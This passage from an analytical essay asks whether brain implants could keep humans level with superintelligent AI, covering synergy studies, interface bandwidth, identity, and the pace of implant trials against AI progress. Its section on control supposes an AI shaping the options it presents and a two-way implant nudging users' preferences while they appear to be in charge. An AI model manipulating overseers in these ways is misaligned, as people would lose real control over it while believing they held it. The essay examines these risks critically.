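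The 0.35 is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experimenters never tested the AI by itself. It may also be somewhat too high, because luck partly determines whether the human or the AI scores better in a given experiment, and the team is then compared with the higher score. On the other hand, the analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the AI systems in it were weaker than those available now. People would find it harder to contribute when working with a stronger AI.

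Better teamwork might help. Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the 74 studies behind the original meta-analysis and found positive synergy where participants received both explanations from the AI and feedback on whether the answers had been right. Explanations without feedback were associated with negative synergy. This fits the formula for Δ, because people who learn where an AI goes wrong can raise c without raising d. But feedback requires someone to find out the right answer, which may take minutes or months for a chess move or a diagnosis. For much of what a superintelligence might propose, such as a reform of the world's financial system, people might learn the answer too late or never.

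In these experiments, people fell behind mainly because they trusted the AI at the wrong times, not because they typed too slowly. An implant would do little to fix this unless it also improved their judgement.

### What people still add at the frontier

Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. For those problems, people supplied the questions and did some checking afterwards, since OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error the day after posting them.

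Posing a good question is a real contribution, but it takes very little bandwidth. If a prompt ran to 200 words, it contained about 1,000 bits and a person could dictate it in 75 seconds, so an infinitely fast implant would have saved about a minute per problem.

The evidence from software is more encouraging for people. In the same month, according to Decrypt, Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The company has a strong incentive to remove people who only slow the work down, so this is good evidence that Δ is still above zero there. It is weaker evidence of how large Δ is, because steering could mean an afternoon of redesign or one sentence of instructions. Δ may also shrink. A month later, the head of the laboratory, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said recursive self-improvement, in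 which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, was a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

The engineers who steer this code use keyboards and screens. They contribute because they know or notice things about the product that the AI does not yet handle, not because their link to it is fast. If AI catches up in those areas, it will no longer need this input, and a faster link would not change that.

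### Whether a faster link gives control

Musk has suggested that implants could help with the control problem. This is a separate question, because people who add nothing to an AI's performance might still decide what it does. He has not spelled out how implants would help, but there are at least two ways they might. They could let people tell an AI much more about what they want, including reactions they never put into words. They could also let people intervene sooner when the AI does something they dislike.

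Suppose an AI is redesigning a city. A resident who answers ten yes-or-no questions a second, about the limit Zheng and Meister think possible, could settle 36,000 small matters in an hour. An implant with the 1,000 bits per second Musk hopes for could transmit the same answers in 36 seconds, but the resident would then have only a thousandth of a second to form each opinion, which is too little time for anyone. The implant might instead detect brief unease when the resident sees a plan. That could be a useful warning, but as Jiang argues, a feeling that software detects is not yet a decision the person has made.

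Intervening sooner poses a similar difficulty. The command "stop" is one bit of information, and an implant might save the fraction of a second it takes to press a key. But the resident first has to realise that something is wrong, which could take weeks if the fault is in the drainage.

The most serious objection is that a person who can't follow an AI's reasoning doesn't steer it. A chess novice with a veto over a strong engine's moves has some power over the game, but can't use it to win or to get anything else they want, because they can't tell which moves lead there. An AI could explain its options in simpler terms, but the person's control would then depend a good deal on how it simplifies them. If all three plans on the resident's screen involve demolishing the same street, the resident can't save the street by choosing among them.

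A defender of Musk could reply that people often control things they don't understand. Few patients could check a surgeon's reasoning, yet they decide whether to have the operation. This works because patients can look at a surgeon's results and ask another surgeon, and because regulators who understand surgery can ban bad surgeons from practising. No human expert could check a superintelligence in this way. Other AI systems might, but then people's control would depend on whether those systems were reliable, and the implant would contribute little.

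The reply does show that control doesn't require equal speed or ability. A rider can control a much faster and stronger horse with a few signals from the reins and legs because the horse is trained to respond to them. People could instruct an AI by telephone if it reliably did what they asked, and sending the instructions a hundred times faster wouldn't make it reliable if it wasn't already. The hard part of the control problem is building an AI that reliably does what people ask, and bandwidth has very little to do with that.

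A two-way link could even reduce a person's control. Kahn and colleagues described the danger of machines using implants to control people, which could happen without moving anyone's limbs. Stimulation has already changed how well epilepsy patients remember words, and a more precise implant might make one option feel slightly more appealing than another. The person would then sincerely approve that option, and they would still appear to be in charge in a log of their commands.

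An implant that only records, as the N1 does in its current trials, avoids this danger, though an AI could still try to persuade the user through a screen. But an implant that put knowledge into the brain, as premise 3 requires, would have to change the brain that was supposed to supervise the AI. The better it worked, the harder it would be for the user to tell which beliefs were their own.

In If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares object to competing through better interfaces because an AI can use any channel that a person can, at a far greater scale. If an implant let someone download experiences and run ten computers by thought, an AI could do the same ten thousand times faster while running a million computers. They compare augmented humans to cyborg horses built with the technology of 1908, which could not have competed with the Model T.

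Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is very strong against equal speed and equal ability, since an improved interface gives the person nothing that the AI lacks. It is weaker against control, because a person who gives instructions doesn't have to be faster than the machine that follows them. They don't think people would have that kind of control over a superintelligence, but they need other arguments to show it. They also favour making people smarter, in the hope that smarter people could help humanity find a way out of the danger. That aim is more modest than keeping pace with AI, and it doesn't require meeting any of the five standards.

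### Who would be level

All five standards can apply to one person or to humanity as a whole, and proponents tend to move between the two. Musk has spoken of a future controlled by the combined will of the people of Earth, but each person would need a separate implant. At a million people a year, surgeons would need 8,000 years to reach everyone alive today, and at 100 million a year they would still need 80 years.

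For a long time, then, a successful enhancement implant would keep only a small group level with AI, and everyone else would be behind both that group and the AI. Gordon and Seth list inequality among the main ethical problems of enhancement implants. It would be especially serious if the implants let people control a superintelligence, because a few hundred people with that control would have more power than any government has had.

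People without implants could still have a say if people with implants represented them, as members of parliament represent voters. But voters can remove a member of parliament partly because they are roughly as capable as the person they elected and can follow enough of that person's work to judge it. If the implants worked as well as Musk hopes, representatives who had them would have the same advantage over their voters that a superintelligence would have over people today, and humanity would have to solve a version of the control problem for its own representatives.

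### Whether the hybrid would still be the person

A hybrid that matched a superintelligence would probably do most of its thinking in its artificial part. The philosopher Susan Schneider, in *Artificial You* (2019), doubts that a person would survive such a merger. Kurzweil's optimism depends on the view that a person is a pattern of information, which could continue in silicon as well as in neurons. Schneider objects that patterns can be copied. If a machine ran a perfect copy of your pattern while you were still alive, the copy would not be you, so having the same pattern is not enough to make something the same person. Enhancement also changes the pattern, and nobody has said how much it can change before the person is gone. Someone who replaced more and more of their brain to keep up might therefore cease to exist at some point, even if the resulting being was very capable and had their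 memories.

One reply is that people already survive enormous changes. A woman of eighty shares few opinions or abilities with the girl she was at five, but we still call them the same person because each stage grew out of the one before. The philosopher Derek Parfit went further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that what matters in survival is that memories, intentions and character continue in the right way, even if strict identity is lost. On that view, a slow merger with AI need not be worse than growing up.

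The reply works well for an implant that enlarges someone's working memory, but much less well for one meant to keep them level with a superintelligence. Growing up takes decades, and at every stage most of the person's thinking draws on what was there before. If an artificial part a thousand times as capable as the brain joined it over a few years, the original person's memories and character would still exist, but very little of the hybrid's thinking would come from them.

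Counting the artificial part as part of the person affects the other standards too. The hybrid would achieve equal ability by definition, since it needs no help from outside its own head. There would also seem to be no separate AI to subtract when working out Δ. But an engineer could still run the artificial part for an afternoon without input from the biological brain and compare the results with those of an ordinary afternoon. If nobody could tell the difference, the brain would have nothing to do, even if we called the whole hybrid a person.

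## Whether implants could improve as fast as AI

An implant good enough to keep someone level with the AI of 2026 would not keep them level with the AI of 2040. Premise 6 therefore requires a capable implant to arrive before AI is too far ahead to match, and later versions to improve about as fast as AI does. Either requirement could fail even if everything described in the other five premises is possible in principle.

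### Neurons recorded and tasks completed

In 2011 the neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording reviewed 56 studies from about five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers recorded at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. They predicted recordings of around 1,000 neurons within about 15 years. In *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later*, Musacchio (2026) finds that they were largely right, since laboratories now routinely record hundreds to thousands.

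More recent estimates of the doubling time are shorter. According to xcorr's *accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), Stevenson lowered the figure to six years and then, in a new analysis, to between 4.5 and 5.6. The same post fits a curve in which progress speeds up, and gets 3.6 years. For optical methods, which detect light from active neurons, it gets a little under two. These methods are approaching a million neurons, but *Statistical mechanics for networks of real neurons* (2024) explains that they need animals genetically modified to produce fluorescent proteins in their neurons. *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (Urai, Doiron and colleagues, 2021) adds that imaging sacrifices some timing, clarity or depth.

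METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tracks their progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. METR (2026) gives a slower doubling time of around seven months for 2019 to 2025.

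| What is growing | Doubling time | Doublings in 7.4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded, 2011 estimate | 7.4 years | 1 |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, Stevenson's later range | 4.5–5.6 years | 1.3–1.6 |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, accelerating curve | 3.6 years | 2.1 |
| Neurons recorded optically, in animals | about 2 years | 3.7 |
| AI time horizon, 2019–2025 | 7 months | 12.7 |
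| AI time horizon, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 24.7 |

The number of recorded neurons doubles about every 7.4 years. At METR's latest rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would double about 25 times in that period, growing by a factor of roughly 27 million. AI would go from tasks of 27 hours to tasks of about 80,000 years, which is a good reason not to treat the trend as a forecast.

Neurons and hours are also very different units. The number of neurons recorded is an input to a device, and doubling it doesn't double what the user can do. A model that can complete tasks that are twice as long doesn't think twice as well either. So the table can't show that AI is improving 25 times as fast as implants.

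Comparing output with output is fairer. The best cursor score in people rose from 3.7 bits per second in 2017 to 11.32 in October 2026, doubling every five or six years, although the tasks differed. Speech implants have become far more accurate since 2023 but hardly any faster. On all these measures, implants take years to double and AI takes months. Even with the fastest estimate for electrodes and the slower one for AI, AI doubles six times for each doubling of the electrode recordings.

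Some of AI's growth may be limited to benchmarks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real research. AI does perform worse there. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, far less than 27 hours.

But OpenAI's figures don't suggest slow growth. In March the agents succeeded at only 23% of those tasks. By October they managed 35% of tasks twice as long. If success falls by another 11 percentage points when the length doubles again, they would have managed about 24% of tasks four times as long. The length they could handle at a given success rate would then have doubled twice in seven months. Naam prefers to measure growth at an 80% success rate, where it has been much slower since June than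 the trend predicts. That is the better standard for work that nobody checks. By that standard, AI could take years longer to leave people behind, but implants would need most of those years just to get through their trials.

### From monkeys to people

Neuralink's next implant could beat the historical trend in electrode counts. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* reported in early 2026 that the company plans to go from about 1,000 electrodes to 3,000. The new implant had not appeared by 30 October, when Tesla Mag still listed it among the projects to come. If someone receives one in 2027, three years after Noland Arbaugh's operation, the number of electrodes in a Neuralink implant will have doubled about every two years. The 100-electrode Utah array went into human testing around two decades ago, according to Swetlitz, Rai and Tong's *What makes brain implants more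 than just a sci-fi fantasy*. Going from there to the 1,024 electrodes in Neuralink's N1 was slower, at about six years per doubling.

In 2019, Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Secretive Brain Tech Company Debuts a Sophisticated Neural Implant* reported that Neuralink could implant more than 3,000 electrodes in a rat or a monkey. More than seven years later, Neuralink has not announced a human implant with that many, so making and inserting the electrodes is evidently not the slowest part of developing one.

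Improving implants is slow partly because it takes time to find out whether they are safe. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom lists infection, bleeding, electrodes that move and cognitive decline among the risks. The Parkinson's patients whose verbal fluency, attention and memory suffered after deep brain stimulation also got worse at naming colours, and reported more cognitive problems than the control group did. This evidence applies only loosely to the N1, whose threads sit near the surface of the brain and, in the current trials, only record. It applies better to implants meant to write knowledge into the brain, which would have to stimulate it. Electrodes have already moved in one Neuralink patient, Arbaugh, whose threads pulled back. Neuralink changed its methods afterwards, and according to Tesla Mag the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants.

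Neuralink reports no serious adverse event caused by the device, but it has too few participants for this to prove much. The true risk of a serious complication could be as high as 13%, because even at that risk the chance that all 21 people enrolled as of January 2026 would avoid one is 0.87²¹, or about 5%. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a thousand, Neuralink would need about 3,000 participants without a serious complication. By this calculation, Musk's condition for offering implants to healthy people, that thousands should have used them for years at minimal risk, is about right.

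Engineers can design an electrode thread in a week, but they need much longer to learn whether scar tissue will have encased it after ten years. Animal studies and accelerated ageing tests give some warning, but neither can replace ten years in a human brain.

Trials add more time. MIT Technology Review gives the example of NeuroPace, which started in 1997 to develop an implant that detects and stops epileptic seizures. It won approval 16 years later, for a serious illness in which brain surgery is already common. The FDA rejected a request from Neuralink before allowing human trials, according to Fierce Biotech's *Neuralink to kick-start 'high-volume production' of brain-computer interface devices, Elon Musk says*. If Neuralink waits for the full data from its LINK trial, sales will start about three years after the trial did. In that time, the length of task that AI can complete would double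 ten times at METR's latest rate and five times at its older one.

LINK is also a trial in people with ALS. Implants for healthy people have to meet a higher standard, because healthy people have more to lose and less to gain. In 2017, MIT Technology Review reported only one known case of a healthy person receiving a brain implant. He was a scientist who went to Central America to have the operation for his own research, and he suffered life-threatening complications. One case can't establish how often healthy people would have such complications.

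Hardware inside the skull is also hard to replace. Vance remarks that Arbaugh, as the first recipient, was by definition getting the worst implant Neuralink would ever make. An AI company can give all its users a better model overnight, and Neuralink can send Arbaugh a better decoder in much the same way, but new electrodes would require another operation. Someone who wanted to keep up through hardware might need surgery every few years for life.

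Less invasive devices avoid some of this. Synchron threads its implant through the jugular vein, so surgeons don't have to open the skull. Its chief executive told Forlini (2026), in *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*, that 15 people now have one. Precision Neuroscience's array lies on the surface of the brain without piercing it. The FDA cleared it in March 2025 for use of less than 30 days, and more than 85 patients had received one by the end of April 2026, according to Swetlitz and colleagues. These devices may well reach healthy people first, but the safer operation would come with a poorer signal.

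### Promises and outcomes

Companies have predicted faster progress than this before. Some of their forecasts have now come due:

| Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017: a cap that types 100 words per minute | 2019 | Shelved in 2021 |
| Musk, 2017: healthy people could be getting implants | 2025–2027 | None in any trial Neuralink has announced |
| Musk, 2019: the first human implant | as early as 2020 | January 2024 |
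| Musk: the first Blindsight implant | end of 2025 | "Soon" |
| Stevenson and Kording, 2011: about 1,000 neurons at once | about 2026 | Met |

Facebook's cap was supposed to shine light through the skull and detect what bounced back. Krishna Shenoy, whose Stanford team then held the record for typing with an implant, told MIT Technology Review that he did not know how such a cap could do ten times better. Facebook did not find a way to do it, and turned to a wristband that reads signals from the muscles.

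Musk's forecast for healthy people comes due in about a year, but the LINK trial alone will take longer than that. The first human implant came about four years later than he had hoped, but it worked. Musk tends to be wrong about when a thing will be built rather than whether it can be. That would be a small fault in most industries, but it is a serious one when implants have to keep up with AI.

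The only forecast in the table that came true on time was an extrapolation from 50 years of data. This gives some reason to trust the trend over the promises, although five forecasts are a small sample and it would be easy to pick others. Swetlitz and colleagues report that Neuralink aims to implant 20,000 people a year by 2031. Forlini puts the number of people with a Neuralink implant at about 26, up from seven a year earlier, an increase of about 19. To meet its target, the company would have to perform about a thousand times as many operations a year, which means doubling the rate every six months for five years, with a device that no regulator has yet approved for sale.

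### The cyborg horse

Yudkowsky and Soares, writing on If Anyone Builds It, accept that a cyborg horse as fast as a racing car is possible in principle. But they argue that even someone who started work two to twenty years before the first mass-market car left the assembly line could not have built one before the first racing cars, or at about the same time.

They don't explain why, but the reason seems to be that a cyborg horse is harder to build than a car. Its builders would need an engine as good as the car's, and would also have to attach it to a living horse without injuring or killing the animal. Similarly, an implant that made someone think as well as a superintelligence would need artificial parts about as capable as the superintelligence, plus a way to connect them to a brain that didn't evolve for such connections. This is close to Bostrom's argument about replacing most of the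 brain.

A hybrid of an old and a new technology can win for as long as the new one has a weakness that the old one makes up for. For much of the nineteenth century, ocean-going steamships also carried sails, because early engines broke down and burned enormous amounts of coal. The combination was better than sail or steam alone, and it stayed competitive for decades. Chess centaurs, which are teams of a human and a computer, were also successful, but for a much shorter time.

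The analogy with sails and engines doesn't show that hybrids never compete, because sails helped ships until engines were good enough for shipowners to stop fitting them. Programmers who steer AI systems are useful hybrids today, but they do it with keyboards. The case for implants depends on people still being useful when implants are ready, and on a slow link being what limits their work with AI.

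The analogy also fits poorly when the hybrid's machine part is the AI itself. A horse standing on the back of a lorry travels as fast as the lorry. Someone whose implant connects them to the latest AI would likewise benefit from each new model without waiting for new electrodes. That hybrid could keep pace with AI indefinitely, because the AI would do all the work, as the lorry does for the horse. The analogy is still as strong as Yudkowsky and Soares take it to be against the hope that the person will go on contributing.

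### If AI speeds up neurotechnology

The growth rates in the table come mostly from a period when people did the research. Advocates of implants expect AI to change that, and it has begun to. Neuralink's record cursor score came from better decoding software. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that a model built for one participant beat another participant's existing decoder with 99% of the model's internal settings unchanged. Future users might therefore need much less calibration.

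Basic neuroscience is speeding up as well. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a research charity, estimated that mapping every connection in a mouse's brain would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost at least $7 billion. Asimov Press's *Building Brains on a Computer* now estimates that about five years and $100 million would be enough, thanks to better microscopy, protein labels that give each neuron its own colour, and AI that checks the tracing. Max Hodak, a co-founder of Neuralink who now runs Science Corporation, told Nuwer (*Max Hodak*, 2026) that neural engineering has changed beyond comparison in the past few years.

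Speeding up one part of a project can save at most the time that part takes. Suppose that a new implant takes ten years, with four for design and analysis and six for operations, follow-up and review. If AI made design and analysis a hundred times faster, the whole project would still take just over six years, making it about 1.7 times as fast. Better regulation could cut some of those six years. Hodak complains that years pass between clear evidence that something is worth trying and the day a patient receives it, and that programmes are essentially paused while regulators review them. But ten years of safety data would still take ten years to collect.

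AI development has fewer such waits, and AI is speeding it up too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR put the figure between 1.3 and 3 times and attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot verify much of the assessment. Still, if AI helps both fields, there is no obvious reason implants should gain more from it.

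Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that neuroscience could speed up AI. To load knowledge into a brain, scientists would have to work out how brains represent it. A partial answer might give AI researchers new ideas before the biologists finished. This is speculative, but it means that even a breakthrough in implants might not close the gap with AI.

### If AI slows down

Implants would have more time to improve if governments or companies slowed or halted AI development, and Premise 6 would then be much more plausible. Yudkowsky and Soares want a halt to AI research, and Infobae notes that Anthropic's chief executive has called for a slower pace.

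How long AI development would have to pause for implants to catch up depends on what the implants are meant to do. The most ambitious designs call for some 300 million connections, about 18 doublings from the N1. That would take 134 years at one doubling every 7.4 years, or 65 years at one every 3.6 years. A technique quite different from electrodes might be quicker. With electrodes improving at these rates, the pause would have to last for generations, and people would fall behind again if AI then resumed its earlier pace.

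A shorter pause could work for the smaller aim that Yudkowsky and Soares support, which is to make some people smart enough to help with the danger. A few hundred researchers who were somewhat better at spotting flaws in a safety argument might help a great deal, and this wouldn't require operating on billions of people or making anyone as smart as a machine.

It still requires premise 4. The best evidence that implants can improve thinking is a modest gain in word recall, mostly among epilepsy patients with poor memories, so implants are not the obvious way to get smarter safety researchers. Other forms of enhancement, such as drugs, might arrive sooner. Timing is also a problem, because the researchers would have to do their work before someone built a superintelligence. The Asimov Press essay is by someone who began studying brain emulation, the attempt to run a copy of a brain on a computer,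 mainly in the hope of making AI safer. The writer now thinks that someone may well emulate a human brain within the next few decades, but is less certain that it would help with AI, given how fast AI is moving.
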